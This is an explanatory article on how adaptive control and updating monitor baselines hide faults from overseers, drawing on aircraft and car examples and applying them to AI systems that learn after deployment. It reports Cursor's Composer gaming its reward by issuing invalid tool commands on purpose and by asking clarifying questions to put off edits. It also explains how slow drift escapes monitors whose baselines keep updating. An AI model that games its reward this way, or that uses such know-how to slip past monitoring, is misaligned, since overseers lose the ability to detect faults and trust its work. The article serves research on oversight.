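# How Online Adaptation Can Hide Faults in Deployed AI Systems

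## Adaptive systems and how their faults are detected

Many machines and computer programs keep adjusting themselves after they enter service. An autopilot may retune itself as an aircraft climbs into thinner air, and a chat assistant may keep notes on its user. This is called online adaptation, which means any change a deployed system makes to its weights (the numbers in an AI model that are set by training), memory or settings in response to what it encounters in use. Adaptation usually makes a system work better, but it can also make a faulty system appear to work normally, a side effect that control engineers have studied since the 1960s.

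The engine computer in most petrol cars is an adaptive system. It adjusts the fuel to keep the mixture at 14.7 parts of air to one of fuel, and an oxygen sensor in the exhaust shows whether the mixture is right. As NYVIP3's *OBD II Readiness Monitors*, a guide to vehicle diagnostics, explains, the computer also compensates for wear by learning corrections for different engine speeds and loads, which it keeps in a table. If a hose cracks and lets in extra air, the sensor detects too little fuel and the computer lengthens the fuel pulses by, say, 15 percent. This returns the mixture to 14.7 to 1, so the car drives normally despite the crack. The warning light stays off as long as the correction remains within the limits in the table. Past those limits, the computer stores a provisional fault code, and the light comes on if the problem recurs during the next three warm-up cycles.

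The California Air Resources Board's rule on car diagnostics requires an alarm when the adaptive fuel control "has used up all of the adjustment allowed by the manufacturer". It also requires an alarm when the fuel system can no longer keep emissions below a set limit. Neither test checks whether the fuel mixture is correct, because the adaptation itself corrects the mixture.

The cracked hose is a fault, meaning a lasting change in a system or its surroundings that an overseer would want to know about. An overseer is a person or separate system responsible for noticing that something has gone wrong. The fuel correction masks the crack, meaning that it removes the visible effect while the fault remains.

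Some AI models now also adjust themselves during use. This raises the questions of whether their adaptation could hide misbehaviour, or a change in their operating conditions, from the people overseeing them, and what would keep such faults detectable. The theorems on this subject concern controllers that can be described by a short set of equations. No one can describe a language model that way, so a theorem about an autopilot can at most justify looking for the same effect in an AI system, and measurements are needed to establish whether it is there.

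### The feedback loop and what adaptation adds

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, whether it is an aircraft, an engine or a chemical process. In a feedback loop, a sensor measures what the plant is doing, and a controller compares that measurement with a target and sends the plant a command meant to shrink the difference, called the error. The plant responds, and the sensor measures again. In an ordinary loop, the controller's settings, such as how large a command it issues for a given error, never change.

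Fast aircraft meet such different conditions in one flight that no single set of controller settings works well throughout. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) reports that autopilots were the original motive for adaptive control, and that an adaptive controller was flying on the X-15 rocket plane by the 1960s. The paper traces one of the first definitions of an adaptive system to 1957, as a system that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it.

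One common design adds an identifier and a design rule to the loop. The identifier estimates the plant's parameters from recent commands and measurements, and the rule resets the controller to suit the estimate. For example, if an aircraft's nose turns at a rate *b* times the movement of its tail surface, the identifier estimates *b*, and the rule sets the controller's gain (the size of its response to a given error) in inverse proportion to that estimate. If the estimate of *b* halves, the gain doubles, and the aircraft handles as before.

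Other designs skip the estimate of the plant and adjust the controller directly. The earliest well-known one, the MIT rule of 1958, does so with a single line:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -k\, e\, \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta}$$

Here θ is a controller setting, *e* is the gap between the plant's actual output and the desired output given by a reference model, and *k* sets the speed of adjustment. The rule moves θ in whichever direction shrinks the gap, and stops when the gap reaches zero. The formula doesn't depend on what caused the gap, so the rule responds in the same way to a gust, a worn part or a broken one.

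Controlling a plant well and learning how it behaves are separate tasks, a point that Annaswamy and Fradkov trace back to the field's early years. A controller that holds the plant too steady learns little about it, but constantly varying the inputs to learn more results in poor control.

The speed of adaptation also matters. In a 2005 paper on the failures of adaptive control, the control theorist Brian Anderson distinguished three time scales. The fastest is the time the plant and controller take to settle after a disturbance. Identification is slower, because the identifier has to collect enough measurements to form an estimate. The plant itself should change most slowly. When the three time scales are far apart, the controller can be treated as fixed while the loop settles, and the plant can be treated as fixed while the identifier forms its estimate. Neither approximation holds when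 the time scales are close together. The MIT rule, for instance, can make a system unstable when the adjustment lags too far behind the error.

An adaptive controller can follow slow changes but struggles with abrupt ones, which makes gradual faults harder for an overseer to notice. A sudden breakage at least causes a disturbance while the identifier catches up, whereas a fault that develops at the pace of ordinary wear looks like ordinary wear to the identifier.

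### Residuals and thresholds

A fault monitor calculates what a measurement should be and subtracts this expected value from the measured one. The difference is called the residual, and the monitor raises an alarm if the size of the residual exceeds a threshold.

The expected value often comes from a simulation that runs alongside the plant. *Credible Autocoding of Fault Detection Observers* (2013) sets out the simplest version, called an observer. It receives the same commands as the plant and predicts the output, and the monitor feeds part of each prediction error back in to keep the simulation on course. Write *e* for the error in the simulated state, *f* for the fault and *r* for the residual. With a single state and convenient numbers, the equations reduce to:

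$$\frac{de}{dt} = -2e + f, \qquad r = e$$

With no fault, any initial error dies away and the residual goes to zero. A constant fault of size 1 raises the residual to 0.5, where it stays as long as the fault lasts.

Real residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate, so the monitor needs a threshold. *A Novel Fault Detection Approach combining Adaptive Thresholding and Fuzzy Reasoning* (2012) describes the choice of threshold as a compromise, because the monitor misses faults if it is too high and raises false alarms if it is too low. If the noise follows a bell curve and the monitor checks once a second, a threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm about every six minutes. Raising it to four standard deviations stretches that to more than four hours. But a fault that shifts the measurement by three standard deviations then trips the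 alarm on only 16 percent of checks, compared with half at the lower threshold.

Feedback makes faults harder to detect even when nothing adapts, because the controller counteracts the effects of a fault as it would any other disturbance. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) makes this point about closed loops and tests three detection methods on a propeller-driven rig. All three detected one of the faults, a small mass fixed to a motor. So feedback alone does not necessarily prevent a monitor with a good model of the plant from detecting a fault.

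Adaptation of the model is a different matter. Return to the observer above and set the threshold at 0.4. The fault of size 1 trips the alarm after about 0.8 seconds, and the alarm stays on. Now let the simulation learn. Give it a correction term *c*, meant to absorb whatever the model has failed to explain, and let *c* grow at a rate equal to the residual:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -2e + f - c, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = r$$

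For the same fault, the residual is now *t* times e<sup>−*t*</sup>. It rises to 0.37 after one second and then falls back toward zero, and the alarm never sounds. When learning is ten times slower, the residual peaks at 0.47 and the alarm sounds for between four and five seconds, then stops while the fault is still present.

Adaptation and detection conflict even in well-designed systems because they share one signal. Detection works only while that signal is large, but successful adaptation drives it to zero. An engineer can slow the learning to leave more time to notice a fault, but the system then copes less well with legitimate change.

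In the example, the fault is still visible in a plot of the correction term *c*, which climbs to 1, the exact size of the fault, as the residual fades. California's rule uses the same fact by setting an alarm on the fuel correction. This works because the engine has a few corrections, each with a known meaning and a known limit. But an AI model may have billions of weights, and no one can say what range of values is healthy for most of them.

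### Where AI systems adapt

How much of this could matter for AI depends on what a deployed model can change. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort AI systems into three levels by where they adapt. At the first level, a model accumulates information during a single session and loses it when the session ends. At the second, the system writes to a store outside the model, such as a file of notes, and reads from it in later sessions. The model's weights stay fixed at both of these levels. At the third, they change in response to experience.

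They call all three continual learning. In the stricter sense of online adaptation that persists and accumulates, only stored memory and weight changes qualify, and these are the levels where a fault could build up over months. The levels also differ in how much an overseer can inspect. A person can read a file of notes, though a long one may be impractical to read in full, but can't directly read a change spread across the weights.

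All chat assistants and AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) now adapt within a session, and stored memory is common. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 forum post, describes memory features as standard in Claude and ChatGPT, which summarise past conversations into a profile of the user and give it to the model at the start of the next one. Coding agents reload instruction files every session. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey, finds that updates have spread from the model's parameters to several kinds of store outside it.

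Models do not yet learn very much from these stores. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models improve with experience on expert-validated tasks. Agents frequently overfitted to what they had just seen or failed to reuse what they had learned earlier. Simply leaving past experience in the model's context worked better than systems built to manage memory. These results offer an overseer little reassurance, because an agent that overfits to its last few observations is still changing its behaviour, even though the change is not an improvement.

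Changes to the weights of a product already in use are rarer. The clearest case is Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it on which suggestions users accept. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model learns to show nothing when *p* is below 25 percent. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. But the formula gives an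 accepted suggestion with a subtle bug the same reward as a correct one.

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks, with a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that training went wrong twice. Training originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, and those failures never counted against it. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Under that reward, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling, but Cursor's engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

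Those results were measured in a product with real users. As with the observer with the correction term, the signal that drove the learning stopped registering the fault. Unlike the observer, though, Composer's weights do not change while somebody is using it. The company retrains the model centrally, tests each new version and releases it only if there is no significant regression. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, describes a similar loop, with an offline update, validation and a controlled release. Such loops test what the model has learned before it is put to use, but which faults they catch depends on what the tests cover.

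In manufacturing, the company MVTec has added a continual learning feature to its machine vision software so that models can adapt to changing production, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026). *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studies Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. In that study, continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives. In predictive maintenance, the model that learns is also the fault monitor, so any mistake it makes about what counts as normal directly affects its alarms.

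Models that update their own weights as they run are still research prototypes. Titans, from Google Research, has a memory module that takes a small training step whenever it receives surprising input. In Hope, from the same researchers, nearly all parameters can change, at different speeds. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* puts the largest Titans experiment at 760 million parameters and the largest model trained from scratch with Hope at 1.3 billion, both small by current standards. Cost is one obstacle to going further, because a provider saves a great deal by running many users' requests through one shared set of weights and loses that saving if each user's copy changes separately.

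The same post states that no frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models, learns in its weights after release, and Pacchiardi and colleagues also class such learning as still under research. Cursor is not really an exception, since each of its versions is frozen too. But each version lasts only a few hours, whereas most other providers released a new model every few months, according to Jackson and colleagues' account of Tab. When a version lasts five hours, knowing that the model is frozen between releases provides much less assurance than it might seem to.

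Much of today's oversight still assumes that a model does not change after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who argue that evaluators should study how a system changes over time, point out that developers use the released version of a model to calibrate its output filters and the monitors that read its written reasoning. In control terms, the expected value comes from the model as it was at release. Later learning cannot shift this value, but the value goes out of date as the model changes for good reasons. Operators must then accept more false alarms, raise the threshold and miss more faults, or recalibrate the monitor on a model that may already have developed a fault.

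## How a controller that compensates for a fault hides it

A few lines of algebra are enough to show a controller hiding a fault. Take a plant whose output *y* is a multiple of the command *u* it receives:

$$y = \theta u$$

Here θ is the plant's effectiveness, such as the heat a heater gives per unit of power, and it equals 1 when the plant is healthy. The target output is also 1. The controller raises *u* while the output is too low and lowers it while the output is too high:

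$$\frac{du}{dt} = k(1 - y)$$

Suppose θ suddenly falls to 0.6. The output also drops to 0.6, and the controller starts to raise *u*. If *k* is 1 per second, the output error is 0.4 times e<sup>−0.6*t*</sup>, which falls below 0.05 after about three and a half seconds and keeps shrinking toward zero. The command settles at 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Someone who watches only the output sees a brief dip and then a plant that looks healthy.

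In a real system, the command *u* has a limit. If that limit is 2, the controller can hold the target only while θ is at least 0.5. When θ is lower, the output is only 2θ.

| Effectiveness θ | Settled command *u* | Settled output *y* | Command still unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.8 | 0 |

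The output is the same in the first four rows, although the plant in the fourth has lost half its effectiveness. The fault shows up instead in the command, which engineers call the control effort, and in the margin left before the command reaches its limit.

A gradual fault doesn't even cause a dip. If θ falls by 0.01 a minute, the controller keeps the output error below 0.001 until the command reaches its limit after 50 minutes. An alarm set to sound at an output error of 0.05 goes off two and a half minutes later, when no margin remains. An alarm set at a command of 1.25 would sound 20 minutes after the fault begins, with three quarters of the margin left.

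An alarm on effort can go off when there is no fault, because a healthy plant working against a steady load that takes 0.67 off its output also needs a command of 1.67. In *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops* (2020), Sconyers, Lee and colleagues developed a method for telling faults from such disturbances at a chosen confidence level and false alarm rate. They built a hovercraft as a test vehicle, but their results come from simulation. They say masking can lead to late detection, loss of control and wasted fuel. In the example above, the waste is the extra 67 percent of command.

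An AI agent might similarly hide a fault. If one of its software tools began to fail half the time, the agent could retry until every task succeeded. The fault would then show in the number of attempts instead of the finished work.

### What adaptation adds to ordinary feedback

The controller in this example is not adaptive, because *k* never changes. An adaptive controller that estimated θ and set *u* to one divided by the estimate would settle at the same command and the same output. Adaptation matters more when a fault threatens the loop's stability.

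Verhaegen, Kanev and colleagues (2010), in *Fault Tolerant Flight Control*, give an example with a plant that is unstable without control. A fixed controller keeps it tracking a target until, after 20 seconds, the actuator (the part that carries out the command) loses half its effectiveness. The output then swings more and more widely. If *g* is the fraction of effectiveness that remains, the behaviour of their loop depends on this equation:

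$$s^2 + (1.5g - 1)s + 5g = 0$$

Disturbances die away only if the middle coefficient is positive, which requires *g* to exceed two thirds. The coefficient is 0.5 at full effectiveness and −0.25 at half. The fixed controller therefore works until the actuator has lost a third of its effectiveness, then visibly fails. An adaptive controller that doubled its gain when the effectiveness halved would restore the original equation exactly, so the output would look the same as before the fault. Adaptation thus widens the range of faults that a system can survive and that an overseer who watches only the output can miss.

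### The X-15's adaptive flight control

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how this worked over several years of flying. The X-15 was a rocket plane launched in midair from a B-52 bomber. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is so thin that moving the tail surfaces has almost no effect, and return to dense air minutes later. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, and made 65 flights with it, starting in December 1961.

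The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. A simple electronic model converted each command into the response the designers wanted, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The system subtracted the aircraft's measured rate from the model's rate and multiplied the difference by a gain to move the control surfaces. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, but too high a gain made it oscillate.

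A part called the gain changer kept the gain as high as was safe. It raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared, at the edge of instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. In the reconstruction in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, a filter picks out the part of the controller's output near the frequency where instability would appear. The gain falls if the size of that signal exceeds a fixed set-point and rises otherwise. The gain changer therefore needed no measurement of airspeed or air density. It also could not detect why the controls had become less effective, so it would have raised the gain for a weak actuator just as it did for thin air.

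The adaptive system made the aircraft respond almost identically at nearly all flight conditions where the air was dense enough for the control surfaces to work, and the designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. The largest improvement came during re-entry, when the system damped out most of the aircraft's oscillations before the air thickened. With the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s, the oscillations usually continued into the period of rapid deceleration. In the report, an X-15 pilot called the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" in ballistic flight and re-entry. In denser air, pilots rated the two systems about the same.

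The system also compensated for physical changes to the aircraft. Technicians once fitted a warped tail panel that had been removed from another aircraft because it made that aircraft roll. Another time, they coated one side of the tail with experimental heat-shield material, making it an inch thicker than the other side. According to NASA, neither change affected the handling. Engineers knew about both changes because they had made them deliberately, but a pilot could not have discovered them from the way the aircraft flew.

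NASA describes several of the pilots' cues as "masked". Extending the landing gear or flaps normally tips an aircraft slightly, but the system cancelled this, along with changes of balance near the speed of sound and differences between the left and right sides. Within the limits of its control authority, it also cancelled the sideways push of a misaligned engine. Pilots generally liked the automatic compensation but were uneasy about losing familiar signs, such as the slight tip that confirms the gear has moved after they move the lever. The feel of the stick did not change with airspeed either. Before landing, some pilots set the aircraft to pitch nose-down so that they would have to pull on the stick, as they would in an ordinary aircraft.

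Adaptation caused only part of this. NASA attributes most of the unusual handling to the rate-command feature, which held the aircraft's attitude unless the pilot commanded a change. A fixed-gain system with the same feature would have hidden many of the same cues. The gain changer added a response that stayed constant as conditions changed.

#### The failure record

In 65 flights, the system had two persistent failures that affected its performance. The pilot noticed one and reported that the aircraft was out of trim in yaw. Eight other electronic components failed without affecting performance in flight, and only maintenance technicians found those failures.

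NASA credits adaptation with only part of the reason nine out of ten failures went unnoticed, along with redundancy and monitors designed to fail safely. Nearly everything except the actuators was duplicated, and either channel could control an axis by itself, so the aircraft kept flying when one channel failed. The remaining gain changer then tried to supply the missing gain, which made up for the lost strength. With two fixed-gain channels, the response might have weakened enough for a pilot to notice. For some other failures, the monitors switched off both adaptive channels and left the aircraft on fixed-gain backups, so adaptation played no part in hiding those.

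NASA does not say which mechanism covered which failure. The eight failures that left performance unchanged mainly show redundancy working as intended, and inspections on the ground found them. The second performance failure comes closest to a masked fault, because the system was working worse and the pilot did not report it. In that case, a trained pilot's impression of the handling was not a sufficient check on the system's condition, but we cannot tell from one case how often adaptation hides faults.

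The gain changer could also set the wrong gain. It responded to electrical noise as if it were oscillation, and on one flight it cut the gain so far that the pilot switched to manual thrusters. Large stick movements caused the opposite error by saturating the electronics and masking the oscillation, so the gain rose past the safe value. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

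A subtler problem appeared in steady flight. Slack in the mechanical linkage kept small movements from reaching the control surfaces, so the gain changer detected no oscillation and the gain slowly rose. The next larger movement set off brief shaking, which resembles a burst, a sudden temporary failure after parameters have drifted. Engineers fitted flow restrictors and changed the gain computer so that the gain dropped before the shaking grew large enough for the pilot to notice. These changes made the aircraft better to fly but removed the pilot's only direct sign that the gain had been too high. Instruments recorded the gains on every flight, so engineers could still find such episodes afterwards.

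### The fatal flight of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 with an adaptive flight control system broke up in the air, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with such a system. The investigations do not support treating the accident as an example of a controller that hid a fault until too late.

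In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the accident to an experiment mounted on a wingtip. One minute after launch, arcing in the experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. During that time Adams reported two malfunction lights and the loss of the pitch and roll dampers, and had no reliable control of the aircraft. Ground controllers received erratic data but kept telling Adams the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted sideways and entered a spin at about Mach 5. It came out of the spin upside down and diving. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and the aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that.

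In their analysis, the electrical disturbance started the accident, and the loads from the MH-96's oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the system off when changing to manual control. NASA's 1971 account also lists saturation as a cause, because pitch and roll shared the same tail surfaces and commands on one axis left no surface travel for the other. The motions that followed the spin continued until the loads exceeded the aircraft's structural limits.

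Dydek and Annaswamy, of MIT, and Lavretsky, of Boeing, simulated the flight, working from the radio transcript because they had no recorded flight data. They assumed that the disturbance made the right-hand tail surface 80 percent less effective. The simulated aircraft then drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path, spun and began to oscillate. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the spin or the recovery from it. Dydek and colleagues conclude that the sudden change moved the aircraft too far from the conditions the controller was designed for, and that the controller's gains could not adjust enough. Their simulation shows that such a loss of effectiveness would have been enough to cause a crash, but it cannot show that the loss occurred.

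The electrical-fault explanation has better support because *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) is based on reconstructed flight data. The paper points to failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments, and to oversights in the design of the pilot's displays.

These analyses contain no claim that the adaptive controller hid a fault by compensating for it. Barshi and colleagues do conclude that Adams was very likely unable to recognise the control problems, but they blame the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting him when signs of malfunction were available. The accident demonstrates a separate danger of adaptive control: a gain pushed to its limit can make the controller itself destructive.

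### When a person has to take over

Masking often does the most harm when a person takes control from an automatic system. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes this argument about chemical plants and other industrial processes, with examples from aircraft. Sudden breakdowns are fairly easy to identify, but automatic control can "camouflage" a developing failure by counteracting each change in the plant, so no trend is apparent until the failure is beyond control.

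By then the operator is poorly prepared to help. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. Manual skills also fade without use. Operators who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this and must handle a plant that is behaving abnormally.

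Bainbridge recommends that the automatic equipment also monitor for unusual movements of the plant's variables, and that "automatic systems should fail obviously". However, Bainbridge acknowledges that an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a passenger would prefer a controller that compensates without warning to one that gives a warning and shuts off. The advice is easier to follow if the controller keeps compensating and reports how much it is compensating. Bainbridge argues from earlier research and does not measure how often automatic control hides a failure.

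A similar accident happened two years later. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The autopilot was an ordinary feedback loop with fixed settings, and even without being adaptive it was enough to cause trouble.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the three remaining engines pushed the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. It could move these only as far as a pilot would by turning the control wheel about 22 degrees. For 3 minutes and 40 seconds the aircraft slowed, and the autopilot needed more and more left wheel to keep the wings level. For most of that time the heading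 changed by only about 4 degrees, and the captain's attitude display showed level wings or a very slight left bank. By the end, the wheel was at 22.9 degrees, so the margin was gone even though the output, in terms of the worked example, was still close to its target.

The captain then disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled to the right and fell into cloud, where the crew lost track of its orientation. They regained control at about 9,500 feet. The aircraft had major structural damage, and two people were seriously injured.

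The flight engineer had reported the engine failure to the captain, but the autopilot hid the growing effort needed to fly with three engines. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain "was not aware of the increasing control inputs", and judged that flying by hand would probably have made them apparent. But it named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Boeing's training manual already contained a safer procedure, in which the pilot trims the rudder until the wheel is roughly centred and only then disconnects the autopilot. The angle of the wheel is a measure of the hidden effort, and trimming the rudder restores the control margin before a person takes over.

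### Compensating and detecting at once

Engineers who work on fault-tolerant control, the design of systems that keep running after something breaks, would object that compensation is the whole purpose of such a controller. A damaged aircraft has to keep flying whether or not anyone has diagnosed the damage. Verhaegen and colleagues cite a Delta flight on which an elevator, the surface that controls pitch, jammed at 19 degrees. The pilot had no indication of what was wrong but landed safely using the other controls.

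They divide such systems into two kinds. A passive system uses one fixed controller, robust enough to tolerate certain expected faults, and never tries to detect them, so it masks them by design. An active system estimates the fault and adjusts the controller to match. The estimate can then serve as the alarm, as the fuel correction does in a car. In the worked example, a controller that sets *u* to one divided by its estimate of θ could alert an overseer whenever the estimate falls below 0.8.

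This works only if the estimate is right. If θ is really 0.6 and the controller estimates 0.5, it sends a command of 2 instead of 1.67, and the output settles at 1.2, a fifth above the target. Verhaegen and colleagues warn that many fault-tolerant controller designs assume perfect fault estimates, while many detection methods don't account for the feedback loop they will operate in. Combining the two can make a system unstable even if each works well alone.

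One way to reduce this danger is to detect the fault before compensating for it. In *Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Class of Nonlinear MIMO Systems*, Zhang, Polycarpou and Parisini start with a baseline controller designed to keep the plant within bounds. An observer runs alongside it, and an adaptive controller takes over only after the residual crosses a threshold. Neural networks then learn the effect of the fault and cancel it.

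The threshold is the largest residual that errors in the model could produce without any fault. With a single state and convenient numbers, the equation for the residual *e* is:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -2e + f + \eta$$

Here *f* is the fault and η is the model error, which the designer must know never exceeds some bound, say 0.2. Model error alone can then hold the residual at no more than 0.1, so 0.1 becomes the threshold once any starting error has died away. A constant fault of size 0.5, with no model error at the time, pushes the residual toward 0.25. Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on how long detection can take:

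$$D = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\bar{e}}{M}\right)$$

In this formula, λ is the observer's decay rate (2 in the example), *ē* is the threshold, and *M* is the amount by which the fault and model error together exceed the bound. For the fault of size 0.5, *M* is 0.3 and detection takes at most 0.42 seconds. If *M* were 0.01, detection could take 1.9 seconds.

A fault of size 0.15 with no model error raises the residual to 0.075, which does not trigger the alarm. Only faults larger than 0.4, twice the bound, are certain to trigger it, because model error may offset a smaller one. The baseline controller keeps counteracting an undetected fault, so the design can still hide small faults indefinitely. A tighter bound would catch more of them, but if the true model error exceeded that bound, the system could raise a false alarm and start adapting to a fault that did not exist.

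Zhang and colleagues prove that all signals in the system stay bounded and that the output returns close to its target after the fault is detected. The proof assumes that sensors measure the plant's full state, that the model error has a known bound, and that the fault becomes detectable before the plant runs out of control. Before detection, the proof guarantees only that the plant stays within bounds, so control may be poor.

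## Why slow change escapes a baseline that keeps updating

A fault can go unnoticed even when nothing compensates for it, if the monitor's baseline shifts with the fault. The baseline is the record of normal behaviour against which a monitor compares new measurements. Engineers often have it update automatically because machines wear in, seasons change and users pick up new habits, all of which would set off alarms if the baseline were old. But the update rule adjusts the baseline in the same way whether a change is harmless or a fault.

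### How the residual fades

The simplest updating baseline *b* moves a fixed fraction λ of the way toward each new measurement *x*:

$$b \leftarrow b + \lambda (x - b)$$

The residual is *x* − *b*, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold *h*. Suppose the measurement jumps by δ and stays there. The first residual is δ, and each update closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap, so after *t* updates the residual is:

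$$r_t = \delta (1 - \lambda)^t$$

With λ = 0.05 and *h* = 1, a jump of 3 sets off the alarm at once, but after 22 updates the residual is below 1 and the alarm stops, even though the measurement has not returned to its old level.

A steady change may never set off the alarm at all. If the measurement rises by *s* at every step, each step adds *s* to the residual and each update removes a fraction λ of it:

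$$r_{t+1} = (1 - \lambda)\, r_t + s$$

The residual stops growing when the two effects balance, at *s*/λ, so the alarm never sounds if *s* is below λ*h*. With *s* = 0.04, the residual climbs toward 0.8 and stays there. After 1,000 steps, the measurement has moved 40 units, forty times the threshold, without setting off the alarm. The limit *s*/λ does not depend on the total distance moved, so this monitor responds only to the speed of a change.

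Updating the baseline more slowly lets the alarm detect slower changes. With λ = 0.005, the alarm sounds on the 27th step of the same rise, but a legitimate jump of 3 keeps it on for 220 measurements instead of 22.

Noise makes a fault somewhat harder to hide. If the measurements have a standard deviation of one third, so that the threshold is three standard deviations, a residual of 0.8 triggers the alarm on about 27 percent of checks, which an overseer would surely notice. But if the measurement rises by only 0.01 per step, the residual settles at 0.2, and alarms increase from about three to about eight per 1,000 checks, which is easy to attribute to chance. Over those 1,000 checks, the measurement moves by 30 standard deviations.

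### Frozen baselines and running totals

Freezing the baseline so that adaptation cannot change it removes the problem. The rise of 0.04 per step then crosses the threshold on the 26th step, and the alarm stays on.

Small changes call for something more sensitive than a single threshold. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the residuals:

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S + (x - b) - k)$$

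The slack *k* is subtracted at every step so that ordinary noise does not build up, and the alarm sounds when the total *S* exceeds a limit *H*. Suppose *k* is 0.25, *H* is 5, and the measurement jumps by 0.5, half the single threshold. With a frozen baseline, every measurement adds 0.25 to the total, and the alarm sounds on the 21st. With the updating baseline, the residual drops below the slack after 14 measurements, so the total peaks at 1.6 and then falls back to zero.

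This table gives the measurement on which each monitor first sounds, with no noise and λ = 0.05:

| Change | Single threshold, updating baseline | CUSUM, updating baseline | Single threshold, frozen baseline | CUSUM, frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 0.5 | never | never | never | 21st |
| Rise of 0.04 per step | never | 30th | 26th | 22nd |
| Rise of 0.01 per step | never | never | 101st | 57th |

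The running total helps an updating baseline detect slower changes. The minimum detectable speed falls from λ*h* to λ*k*, here from 0.05 to 0.0125 per step, but a slow enough change always escapes.

The frozen baseline also has a drawback, because every alarm in the last two columns would go off even if the change were legitimate, and would continue until somebody reset the baseline. A CUSUM test would usually be the first to flag a harmless change because it is the most sensitive.

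### Charts that learn normal as they go

Statisticians developed these tests for control charts, which plot a measurement of product quality against limits. Engineers usually calibrate a chart on data they know to be good before monitoring starts. A self-starting chart skips this step and estimates the normal mean and spread from the measurements collected so far.

Its baseline is the average of all earlier measurements, so each new one counts for less than the last. If the process shifts by δ after τ normal measurements, the residual after *k* shifted ones is, on average:

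$$r = \delta\, \frac{\tau}{\tau + k}$$

The residual falls by half once the chart has as many shifted measurements as normal ones, whether that number is ten or a hundred. The shifted measurements also increase the estimated spread, which makes the residual look even smaller.

Bourazas (2024), in *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*, measured the resulting delays in simulation, with charts set to give a false alarm every 370 observations on average. When the mean shifted by half a standard deviation after only 10 normal observations, a standard self-starting CUSUM took 289 to 332 observations to detect it, depending on the slack, which is hardly sooner than a false alarm would have come anyway. After 100 normal observations, the delay was 46 to 105. A shift of two standard deviations was much easier to detect, taking 12 to 37 observations after 10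 normal ones and four or five after 100.

Long after a change, the running estimate consists almost entirely of data from after the change, so the charted quantity behaves as it did before and the process appears to be in good order. Bourazas (2026) calls this effect "shift absorption" in the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*. Lombard, Hawkins and Potgieter (2017) derive it for charts that monitor directions or times of day in *Nonparametric CUSUM Charts for Circular Data*. Lombard and colleagues conclude that users must act as soon as a change is diagnosed, because the evidence fades as the estimate updates.

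One change-detection procedure restarts its control chart after each alarm, taking a new baseline from data after the estimated change. It found five separate changes in 306 records of the time of day when a patient's blood pressure peaked. Without restarts, the baseline used to detect each later change would have mixed data from before and after the earlier ones.

### When bad data enter the baseline

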